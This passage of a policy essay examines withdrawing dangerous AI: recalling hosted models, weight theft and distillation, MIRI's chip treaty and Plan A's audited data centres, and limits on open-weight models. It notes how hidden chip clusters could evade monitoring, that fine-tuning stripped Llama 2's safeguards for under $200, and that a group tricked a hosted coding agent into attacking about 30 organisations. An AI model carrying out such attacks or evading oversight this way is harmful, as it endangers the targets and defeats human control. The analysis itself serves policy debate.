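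Other proposals would withdraw a product from only some of its users. The GUARD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, would prohibit companies from offering minors companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. As introduced, it would also make chatbot companies freeze existing accounts, with no grandfathering, until users proved their age. A similar nationality check might have spared most American customers from the withdrawal in June, if Anthropic had had time to build one.

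Developers have also promised to withdraw dangerous models themselves. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said that if a model became too dangerous for its existing protections and temporary measures were not enough, it would replace the model with a less capable one, or delete the weights if it could not keep them secure. Such a promise can work faster than a law, because the developer usually learns of a danger first. But the developer also decides whether the danger is serious enough, and can rewrite the policy. When officials asked Anthropic to pause in June 2026, it judged the risk acceptable and carried on until they ordered it to stop.

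### Copies that survive a withdrawal

During training, developers regularly save snapshots of a model's weights, called checkpoints, so that a hardware fault does not destroy months of work. They also keep backups, versions from before safety training, and compressed versions that are cheaper to run. An order to delete "Fable 5" that did not mention these copies would leave the company with almost everything it needed to restore the model. The company could also offer the same weights under another name, as it already did with Mythos 5.

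Regulators can check that a provider has stopped offering a model much more easily than they can check that it has deleted the weights, because anyone can send the model a request, and serving millions of people takes large numbers of chips. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, needs about one terabyte and fits on a portable drive, so an inspector who finds no copy on the main servers cannot be sure that none exists.

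Some developers also intend to keep old models. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Researchers may have good reasons to study these models, but a legislature that wanted to remove them permanently would have to override such promises, or at least require secure storage with no outside access.

Theft is a more serious problem, because an order to the provider does not bind whoever has the stolen copy. In 2024 researchers at RAND listed 38 ways attackers might steal weights, from hacking to bribing employees. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. After that, Meta could not recall the model. A thief would still need expensive hardware to run a large model for many users, but a small group of attackers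 would need far less to run it for themselves.

People can also copy much of what a model does without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer collects many answers from one model and trains another to imitate them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with its large R1 model. One of them solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a version of the same small model that learned by trial and error instead.

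DeepSeek was copying its own model, with full access to its reasoning. Copying is harder for an outsider, because a hosted provider can hide the model's reasoning and close accounts that send suspicious numbers of requests. The US government nevertheless accuses DeepSeek and other leading Chinese companies of systematically taking capabilities from American models, according to National Herald's *US bars government agencies from using China's DeepSeek AI tools*. China denies that its companies' progress comes from stolen trade secrets. If the American accusation is right, withdrawing a hosted model prevents further copying but leaves every model already trained on its answers in use. Speed therefore matters more than it did with PCB transformers, because nobody could copy a transformer by using it.

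### Banning a product or a capability

The June order covered two models and none of their competitors. Six days later, in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether the worrying capability was unique to those two or also present in unrestricted models, including ones anyone can download, and whether the department had tested all models against the same standard. These were the right questions, because if several rivals can do the same thing, attackers can switch as easily as honest customers, and the order mainly takes away one company's business.

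A ban by name makes more sense when the danger comes from the supplier. On 19 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security told civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them, partly because sensitive data might reach China. An equally capable American model would not carry the same risk of sending data there. The order also covers other companies' services that use DeepSeek's model, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). Agencies must therefore find out which models their suppliers use, much as the FCC has to look for Huawei chips inside other companies' cameras.

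Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider breaks the rule if it designed the system for this purpose, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without significant technical changes and the provider's safeguards do not reliably prevent this. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*.

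A developer cannot escape this ban by renaming its product, and competitors face the same rule. But regulators must test each system and judge whether its safeguards are good enough, which is harder than checking a name on a list. Measuring general hacking ability would be harder still, because defenders and attackers often ask a model to do the same thing.

The EU rule also lets a provider keep a model that could produce the banned images, as long as its safeguards stop users from getting them. This resembles deactivating a gun, but is much easier to undo. Anthropic can offer the model behind Fable 5 with fewer safeguards whenever it chooses, and already does for the organisations that use Mythos 5.

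## AI chips: proposals to register and collect existing hardware

AI chips are processors designed for the vast number of calculations needed to train and run AI models. American export law limits which of them companies may sell to China. Two recent proposals go much further and would have governments track down the chips that owners already have. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would put almost all AI chips in monitored sites. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. Plan A, the main recommendation of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), would have the United States and China audit each other's data centres. Both let owners keep using most of their chips,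 so they resemble registration with inspections more than a buyback. Both become harder to enforce each time researchers find a way to train a powerful model on fewer chips.

### Why chips attract phase-out proposals

A large model's weights fit on a portable drive, but the chips that trained it fill a warehouse and need their own power supply. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, contained about $7 billion of hardware and drew about 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households use.

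Very few companies can make these chips. According to MIRI, American firms, mainly Nvidia, design the vast majority of them, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all of those designs in a couple of plants. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that etch the smallest circuits, and three firms dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. A government registering every new chip would therefore have far fewer factories to inspect than one registering every new rifle.

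Controlling chips would also limit what people can do with a stolen or copied model, because they need chips to run it. But people can use the same chip to train a dangerous model or to run a chatbot that answers questions about phone bills. One chip is harmless, and the danger comes from thousands running together for months. The proposals therefore count and monitor chips instead of banning them, and MIRI's treaty limits how many may run together in one unmonitored place.

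### MIRI's draft treaty: 16 chips outside monitored sites

The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, AI much better than people at all mental tasks, until researchers know how to build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train a new model. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and training with 10²² to 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could lawfully train another model on that scale. People could still use existing models.

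To enforce these limits, the coalition has to know where the chips are. The treaty measures them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any hobbyists would reach the limit by accident.

Owners of large data centres could keep them where they are but would have to admit inspectors. Owners of smaller collections might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do. The treaty's main text states that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but it offers owners no compensation. An owner who keeps the chips and can still use them has lost less than a New Zealander who had to hand in a rifle to be crushed. But a company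 that bought its chips mainly to train leading models could no longer use them for that purpose.

Investigators would start with the records of chip makers and dealers, and the law would require owners to report their chips. Intelligence agencies would look for buildings that use unusual amounts of electricity, and study satellite images and other public evidence. Whistleblowers could report hidden sites, and a country that suspected another of cheating could demand an inspection within 24 hours.

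Chips are harder to find at smaller sites. A data centre with 100,000 H100s is very hard to hide, and intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000. A hundred H100s, with their servers and cooling, need roughly as much power as a supermarket, so electricity records would not reveal them. Enforcing the treaty's limit of 16 therefore depends mostly on sales records and informants.

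Scher and colleagues argue for searching for existing chips, even though factories are producing new ones so quickly that today's stock will soon be a small part of the total. The risk depends on how many chips are unmonitored, and a small share of a huge stock can still be enough to train a dangerous model. They also reject relying on owners to come forward, because China would assume that the United States was hiding chips, and vice versa. Inspectors also cannot yet check chips remotely with much confidence, since an owner could refuse to install the reporting software.

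### Staged introduction, and when chips go dark

Scher and colleagues expect governments to begin with measures to build confidence and share information, and to add binding limits as political support grows. Governments could also collect chips from the largest sites first. Countries might, for example, declare every site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and every site with more than 10,000 within the next thirty, then move on to smaller ones. A similar order worked well for PCBs, where the most concentrated equipment was removed first, because a few large items held most of the danger. But chips are easier to move than transformers, and the owner of 200 chips could use the extra weeks to hide them.

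Most chips would keep running under the treaty, and inspectors would confirm that owners had switched off any they could not use safely. If a country kept breaking the rules, the coalition would start with sanctions and could escalate to cyberattacks, then to seizing or disabling its hardware, and in an extreme case to destroying the chips. A country that wanted to leave would have 12 months to help neutralise its chip clusters, and the coalition could still act against it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence.

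Scher and colleagues concede that if the chips stay in place, a government that decided to break the treaty could start a large training run almost immediately, leaving other countries little time to stop it. If the coalition dismantled both the chips and the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose to leave the chips in place because this keeps existing AI services running and is more likely to win political support. In the terms used for guns and transformers, their proposal is grandfathering with inspections and no end date.

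### Plan A: audited data centres in both countries

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group whose earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, described a race to superintelligence that ended badly. Its *Plan A* describes what the group thinks governments should do instead. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues wrote it as a story in which the United States and China make a deal in the late 2020s and delay superintelligence until 2040.

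In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the blogger Scott Alexander sets out the rules of a proposal he helped write. Chip factories and their customers would register with the government and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell a chip. Data centres would also register, and would have to prove that they could withstand cyberattacks. Those that train models would publish basic facts, such as the size of each training run, and show that they were running the software they claimed to run. Eventually every chip would contain software that let either government stop the chip. Until engineers had built that software, data centres would have cruder off switches.

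In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander explains that the two countries would first locate every chip already in use. Owners would then move them into licensed data centres that the other country could audit. He expects the search to be only slightly harder than controlling the factories, since most chips sit in enormous data centres and investigators can trace the rest through customer records. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready.

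Unlike MIRI's treaty, Plan A lets companies keep training better models, up to a ceiling that both governments raise together. It also lets the number of chips grow. Its register never closes, so it resembles New Zealand's new gun register more than the closed American register of machine guns. According to Alexander's summary, other countries would get data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth. The summary doesn't mention any payment to owners of chips.

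The plan estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting clear evidence of it. A reader quotes this estimate in the discussion below *Additional research for Plan A*. The range is an 80% interval, which leaves a 20% chance that the true figure lies outside it, and it assumes that American officials do their job well. Alexander's figure of 1.5% is slightly above the top of the range.

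In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. China's secret project has about 500,000, while open AI research uses roughly 100 million. With one chip for every 200 used in open research, the secret project would take more than a decade to reach a dangerous lead, according to Alexander. That conclusion assumes that progress depends mainly on the number of chips. The AI Futures Project says that it is substantially uncertain about this and that many members of its team had different intuitions.

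### Laptops, phones and gaming cards

Neither proposal would make people hand in their computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would require linking 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which even the Chinese government could hardly organise in secret.

If sales of consumer hardware were on course to double, Plan A would either cap sales and let manufacturers trade permits under the cap, or require that new consumer chips be unable to train AI. Alexander says that at current growth rates, sales would double in the mid-2030s. Owners could keep their old devices, just as drivers could keep their old cars when regulators tightened emission standards for new ones.

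Graphics cards in gaming computers are harder to classify. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* finds that some of them can handle demanding AI work and that export controls largely exempt them. A treaty that counts H100-equivalents could cover a room full of linked gaming cards, but only if its definition of an AI chip includes them. Otherwise, people building secret clusters could use gaming cards instead, though these would be slower and less convenient.

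### How better algorithms erode the limit

A limit of 16 chips initially looks very safe, because 16 chips would take about 1,980 years to complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about the size of the largest in 2025. This assumes that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is about right for an H100, and does useful work half the time, for a combined 8 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

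But researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. If they cut the requirement by a factor of g each year, the time after y years is

T(y) = 1,980 / gʸ years

Scher and colleagues cite Ho and others, who found that the requirement has fallen about threefold a year. The sixfold rate in the table is an assumption for a case in which progress speeds up, perhaps because AI systems do more of the research.

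| Yearly improvement | Improvement over five years | Time needed by 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 1,980 years |
| Threefold | 243-fold | about 8 years |
| Sixfold | 7,776-fold | about 3 months |

The treaty's legal limit also becomes less effective over time. Sixteen chips would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about six days after five years.

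These times may be too short, because a large model might not fit in the memory of 16 chips while it trains, and some improvements work only in very large training runs. But a determined group could shorten the times by linking several small sites. A hundred sites of 16 chips would cut the 1,980 years to about 20 if they worked together perfectly, though in practice it would take longer because data travels much more slowly between buildings than within one. Alexander says the largest training run spread across sites in this way has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model.

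The coalition could respond to this erosion by lowering the limits. MIRI's treaty would let its technical body do so immediately in an emergency, unless the governing council objects. But to keep up with threefold annual progress, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. The coalition would then have to regulate individual computers, which Scher and colleagues want to avoid.

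They therefore propose restricting the research itself. The coalition would ban work that makes general AI models more capable or makes the treaty harder to verify, while allowing specialised uses such as self-driving cars. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so officials could interview them and protect those who report violations. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only known methods, because a new method would be evidence that somebody had broken the research ban.

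Such a ban would be harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because inspectors can count machines in a building but can't easily detect two researchers developing an idea on a whiteboard. A single idea, the transformer design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation required about sevenfold. Scher and colleagues equate that with roughly two years of ordinary progress. They are right that limits on chips alone would gain only a few years. The treaty's effectiveness therefore depends on the research ban, its most intrusive and least tested part.

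Plan A would make all AI research public, but it would slow the search for better algorithms and let progress come mainly from adding chips. The defence of relying on chips, given in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, is that a hidden project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. The AI Futures Project also records an objection from Tom Davidson, who calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because companies could turn a far larger stock of them to unrestricted research if the deal collapsed. One alternative is to limit the supply of chips and let algorithms improve. A supporter, writing under the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. It would also leave fewer chips to search for, which makes it the closest of these ideas to an ordinary phase-out.

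### How many chips there are and what they would cost

There is no public register of AI chips, so any count is an estimate. Plan A projects a stock of 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. That implies about 50 million at the end of 2026 if the stock doubles every year, or about 22 million if it triples.

The prices are also approximate. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at $500,000, or about $31,000 each. Alexander says the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30% a year, so the computing power of one H100 would cost roughly $22,000 by the end of 2026.

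| Date | H100-equivalents | Price of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026, low estimate | 22 million | $22,000 | $0.5 trillion |
| End of 2026, high estimate | 50 million | $22,000 | $1.1 trillion |
| Start of 2029, Plan A's scenario | 200 million | $10,700 | $2.1 trillion |

Buying every chip would therefore cost thousands of times what Australia paid for its guns in 1996 and 1997. Waiting would raise the cost, because the number of chips grows faster than the price per chip falls. The totals also leave out buildings, power contracts and lost business, for which owners would certainly want compensation. Resale prices for older chips might be lower, but a credible limit on new chips would raise those prices, just as stricter standards for new cars raise used-car prices.

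A government could spend much less by paying only the owners of small collections and letting large companies keep their chips, subject to inspection. If small collections made up 5% of the stock, buying them would cost between $24 billion and $55 billion. Small owners can hide their chips most easily, so paying them would also help with compliance. As with New Zealand's gun buyback, officials would have to base the payments on market prices from before the announcement.

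The first part of a register would be easy to compile because a few American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, own much of the world's AI computing power. Officials could begin by writing to each of them. China's share is harder to establish. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country through 2025, about a third of its total. That puts the total at around two million, or between 8% and 27% of the world's stock at the time, if the calculation from Plan A's figure is roughly right.

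### Export conditions and voluntary tracking

Current American rules cover chip sales abroad but do not register chips in use. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences case by case for exports to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the American think tank IFP, estimates that this could allow exports of up to one million chips. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 in raw calculation, so a million of them would increase China's stock by about half.

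Alexander lists several conditions attached to the licences. Chip makers must check who their customers are, much as banks do, and get proof that those customers check their own customers. They must also certify that their customers' customers keep the chips physically secure, and send the chips to an independent laboratory to confirm that they are no more powerful than reported. Customers must promise not to disclose the weights of a model they trained on the chips without informing the US government. He thinks these rules already go a substantial part of the way to Plan A's, and as far as he knows none of Plan A's critics objected to them. His point is fair with regard to the paperwork, but the rules cover licensed sales of certain chips, whereas Plan A would cover every AI chip in two countries.

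American authorities have also tracked AI chip shipments, without telling the buyers, to see whether they ended up in China, according to *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (Nusca, 2025). Nvidia has developed software that reports where a data-centre chip is running, but its use is optional and it cannot switch a chip off, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*. Honest companies can use the software to show where their chips are, but smugglers will leave it off.

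Enforcement has been weak so far. CNAS (2025), another American think tank, found 132 advertisements for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, though CNAS warns that these claims are probably unreliable.

Chip tracking is also among the steps Kokotajlo wants governments to take soon. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he said the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers largely build on American progress, so slowing one country would slow the other. Starting at home would also let officials find out how many chips a register misses before a treaty depends on it.

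### Surveillance

Critics have called Plan A a "global panopticon". Alexander replies that it treats chip factories and data centres much as American law treats makers and sellers of addictive medicines, who must register, accept inspections and keep their drugs secure, while other people hardly notice the rules. He guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few per cent and move the chip industry from about average to the top 5% of American industries by how heavily they are regulated. An expert he consulted thought the industry would start from well below average.

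The comparison works for the register but not for the monitoring inside the data centres. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that governments would have physical access to readable copies of what passes through the chips. If people come to rely on AI for business, engineering and politics, officials could read almost anything that mattered. Plan A includes a promise that some services will not store users' conversations, but the critique says the full guarantee would cover only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, or 0.05% of the scenario's chips in 2029. Nothing in the deal would force either government to honour the promise, and Plan A's ban on new open-weight models would make it harder for people to avoid the monitored services.

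One of Plan A's authors answered that the plan would still work reasonably well if many more chips ran under the guarantee and without the open-weight ban. He also argued that surveillance would be worse under most rival plans, because fewer companies and countries would control advanced AI. Scher and colleagues defend their treaty similarly, saying that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict publication of nuclear research.

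These replies compare monitoring with a worse future that may not arrive, and governments would gain the new powers whether or not it does. The concession about privacy is more persuasive. Inspectors who want to stop illegal training mostly need to know whether a chip is training a model or running one, and how much computation it has done. They seldom need to read a customer's questions. A legislature could register chips and measure their use without giving officials access to the content, if engineers can build monitors that record only the type and amount of computation.

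### An incentive to hide chips

Companies would hear about the register and the restrictions at the same time, as gun owners in New York and Connecticut did, so some would probably not register all their chips. A company with thousands of employees would find this harder to keep secret than a rifle owner would, but a government that wanted to cheat could help.

Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents have been smuggled, a wide range that reflects how little outsiders know. By the same rough calculation as before, the difference between the low and high estimates equals 5% to 18% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Plan A's goal is to reduce the undetected share to 1.4% or less. The comparison is a little unfair, since inspectors might find a smuggled chip in a large Chinese data centre without knowing how it got there. Still, it makes the plan's estimate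 look optimistic unless governments start tracking chips well before they sign a deal.

Smuggled chips are also hard to register, because owners who declare them may expose their suppliers. An amnesty would help, as it did for unlicensed gun owners in New Zealand who handed in their weapons. Scher and colleagues sensibly want mandatory reporting backed by investigation, but owners of illicit chips would have more reason to report them if they could keep using them at a monitored site.

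### Countries that stay out

MIRI accepts that one country building superintelligence outside the treaty could defeat the treaty's purpose. It replies that a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would control the supply of new chips and could refuse to sell to countries that stayed out. Existing chips in those countries would gradually fail or become obsolete. If the countries lost 15% of their chips a year, their stock would halve in a little over four years. Owners who could not buy replacements would probably repair old chips to keep them running longer, and better algorithms would make up for some of the losses. Members could also ban imports of AI services from non-members, and would offer countries that joined access to computing power and help with the cost of monitoring.

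All this depends on China taking part. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that it would. The critique puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots and many other technologies, so its government may not believe that it needs a deal to prevent an American victory. The author who replied agreed that the argument for a deal would be much weaker if China caught up or didn't see a gap of a few months as dangerous, but added that the United States might then want a deal more than it does now. Without China, a ban on chip sales would still slow smaller countries, but the treaty wouldn't cover the only rival that most American officials worry about.

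### Losing useful computing

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that MIRI's treaty would deny people the benefits of more capable models, possibly for decades. Existing models could continue to help programmers and doctors, and better controls inside the chips would let owners do more with their chips under fewer inspections. Whether that makes up for the lost benefits depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify this loss, but someone who thinks the chance is far lower could reasonably reject the treaty.

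Plan A would sacrifice less computing power in normal times but would expose both economies to a sudden loss of it. Each government could disable the other's chips but would lose its own by doing so, and the plan relies on this threat to deter both from cheating. The critique on LessWrong points out that a government might use the switch in a dispute unrelated to AI, particularly if its own economy depended less on chips. Unlike a missile launch, which radar can detect, a training run that had become dangerous could be identified only by a panel of experts, who may well disagree.

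The plan leaves such disputes to negotiation between the two governments. Its author replied to critics that this would still be better than no deal, and invited them to propose better rules. That may be true for governments that already fear losing control of AI, but other governments will want to know who decides when to use the switch before they connect their hospitals and banks to it.

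## Open-weight AI models: copies that cannot be called back

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and alter it. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have released models this way. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for every customer in one evening because it held the weights. Moonshot could not do the same with Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026, because other people have copies. Britain has passed a law against possessing models adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, and the European Union bans the supply and use of such systems. Plan A would leave old copies alone and stop companies from training open-weight models after 2030.

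### A file as a unit

Someone who surrenders a drive with an AI model on it, unlike someone who surrenders a rifle, may still have a copy at home, in a cloud account or with a friend. Copies cost almost nothing to make, and an inspector who watches the owner delete one cannot tell whether others remain.

DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. About a week later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, counted more than 500 altered versions on the site. People had downloaded these 2.5 million times, five times as often as the original. Download counts don't measure the number of copies. Automated systems often fetch the same file repeatedly, which inflates the count, but one download can also supply hundreds of machines, and nobody records the copies people pass on privately.

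Most people who alter a model have ordinary reasons. They compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples. Perplexity, an American search company, fine-tuned R1 to answer questions that Chinese censors forbid. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish spent less than $200 fine-tuning Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model, which then seldom refused harmful requests.

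Officials can recognise an exact copy of a file by its hash, a short code that software calculates from the contents. But changing just one of a model's billions of weights changes the hash, so a list of banned hashes covers only unaltered copies. A definition based on what a model can do would cover altered versions too, but somebody would have to test each one.

### How copying undermines each stage

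A cut-off date can still stop companies from publishing a model, but most of the later stages no longer work. The owner of a registered copy can make an identical unregistered one. A ban on transfers achieves little if the owner has already shared the file with a dozen people. Paying for each surrendered copy would be counterproductive, because people could make more copies to sell to the state. Deactivation fails because the owner can keep the original file.

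The yearly loss rate, which was 3% in the first section's example, may be close to zero for model files, and the number of copies grows whenever people make them faster than they delete them. Use can fall even if the number of copies doesn't, because people switch to better models, but some old models remain popular for years. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, was still among the most downloaded models on Hugging Face two years later. Someone who wants to make illegal images has no need to replace a model that already does it well enough.

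High compliance also achieves less than it does with guns. Suppose N people hold a model, and each deletes every copy with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person keeps a copy is

P = 1 − pᴺ

| People holding the model | Chance that each deletes every copy | Chance that at least one copy survives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99% | over 99.99% |
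| 1,000 | 99.9% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | almost 100% |

A gun surrender with 99% compliance leaves 1% of the guns, but if 1% of holders keep a model, any one of them can post the file and make it widely available again. Availability alone overstates the harm, though, because most people would not search criminal forums for a banned file. A ban could therefore stop businesses and casual users from using a model while barely affecting skilled attackers.

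### Britain's offence of possessing an image generator

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is the closest any of these laws comes to banning possession of a model. In England and Wales, it criminalises making or adapting a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or possessing, supplying or offering to supply one. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, so the term covers a file of weights as well as a website. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Company managers who consent to the offence can be prosecuted personally, and the offence also covers acts by British citizens and companies abroad.

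The act bans models according to the purpose for which somebody made or adapted them. Renaming or compressing the file therefore makes no difference, but a general image model remains legal even if offenders can misuse it. The government's factsheet, also called *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), confirms that the law targets offenders who optimise models for abuse images and will not criminalise AI developers. Keeping general models legal spares millions of lawful users, but it also leaves offenders with a model from which they can make another illegal version.

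A person has a defence if they received the model unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they had no reason to suspect what it was. Further defences cover criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, and another part of the act lets ministers authorise organisations to hold such models for testing. An internet company that stores a user's file commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and promptly removes it on finding out.

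The law offers existing owners no registration, amnesty or payment. That is reasonable, since nobody has a legitimate interest in keeping such a model and an owner who registered one would be confessing to a serious crime. But without any of these schemes, the state will never know how many people had one.

It is unclear whether the offence has taken effect. The act became law on 29 April 2026, but section 255 lets a minister choose the starting date for most of it. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police, notes that only certain provisions took effect on 29 June, and later that summer the official text still marked section 72 as not in force. In October, the Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) treated adapting and distributing such models as already illegal, possibly because the newspaper took the date the act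 passed as its starting date.

The problem has since grown. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, assessed 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. It assessed 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025. These numbers depend partly on how hard analysts search, and they do not measure how many models exist. A webpage the IWF found is better evidence about the models, because it linked to ones that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

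### What another possession ban suggests about enforcement

Another part of the same act made it illegal in England and Wales, from 6 November 2026, to possess certain pornographic images, including realistic depictions of strangulation. Because possession is a "continuing act", people had to delete their existing files before that date, according to The Indian Express' *UK to ban porn depicting strangulation, incest from November 6* (2026). The government published its guidance three weeks before the ban took effect.

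UA.News' *Britain bans possession of some extreme pornography* reports that Detective Sarah Turner of West Mercia Police said compliance with the ban would be difficult to monitor, and that the head of her unit, Gerard Smith, said officers must concentrate on distributors. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, wanted the government to explain that the ban was mainly meant to clean up pornography sites. She was worried by false claims that police would monitor people's phones.

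Police will probably find most illegal image generators in the same way, on devices they have seized for another reason. They arrest about 1,000 people a month in England and Wales for online child sexual offences. Routine scans at the border are less likely to find them. The act also lets border officers require a suspect to unlock a phone or laptop for a scan of about 15 seconds, but the scan detects only files already in a police database of abuse material, so it would miss a newly altered model.

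Britain has been more cautious about "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude images of real people. The Home Office's police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (October 2026), covers the offences of making and supplying these tools. A law against supply fits what the police say they can enforce, and does not criminalise people who have an old app on a phone they have forgotten about.

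### The European ban on supply and use

The EU's ban on abusive image generators, which began on 2 December 2026, covers putting a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, but not simply having a copy. The AI Act also exempts individuals from users' duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so making such images at home is a matter for national criminal law.

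Publishing a banned system under an open licence does not exempt its developer. But the ban applies to AI systems, and a file of weights alone is normally a model, which becomes part of a system only when someone adds software for using it. A regulator could act more easily against a website that offers to undress people in photos than against an anonymous user who uploads weights. The ban is too recent to judge how well it is enforced.

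### What hosting sites have removed

Removals from hosting sites offer more evidence, although most predate these laws. In August 2024 Runway, one of the companies behind Stable Diffusion 1.5, deleted its copy from Hugging Face. Other users soon put up a mirror on the same site, as anyone who had downloaded the model could.

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in May 2025 after pressure from payment companies. Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt, researchers at Oxford, had found almost 35,000 such models available online, mostly on Civitai, with nearly 15 million downloads in total. In July the news site 404 Media reported that users had reposted more than 5,000 of the removed models on Hugging Face. If the two counts are comparable, about one in seven reappeared there. Others may have moved to private groups, but the removal probably made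 most of the removed models harder for casual users to find.

Regulators can pressure the sites directly. In November 2025 Australia's eSafety Commissioner announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after warnings that Australians were misusing some of its models. The new terms require people who upload models to reduce the risk of misuse, and Hugging Face can be fined if it learns of breaches and does not act. The threat of a fine, like Britain's protection for hosts that remove illegal files promptly, gives a site a strong reason to respond to complaints but not to test every upload.

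### Plan A's ban on new open-weight models

Because recalling released models is unlikely to work, Plan A regulates what companies may train. After 2030 the United States and China would stop large companies from producing new open-weight models, but existing copies would be permanently exempt, as in a sales ban with grandfathering. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander emphasises that nobody would hunt for these copies or check home computers.

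The main argument for phasing out open-weight models is that a developer cannot safeguard a model once others have the weights. Hosted models can be dangerous too, but their providers can watch for misuse. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that tricked Anthropic's hosted coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations in 2025. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The safeguards failed to prevent the attacks, but Anthropic detected the campaign and could close the group's accounts, which the developer of an open-weight model could not have done.

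Alexander also thinks the ban may have little downside, because companies might stop giving away their best models anyway. Recent open-weight models cost over $100 million to train. If a leading model costs $10 billion in 2030, few companies will want to release it for free. This argument is weaker for any particular dangerous ability than for the most advanced models. If the computation needed to produce a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, an ability that costs $10 billion in 2030 would cost about $41 million in 2035, even if chips became no cheaper.

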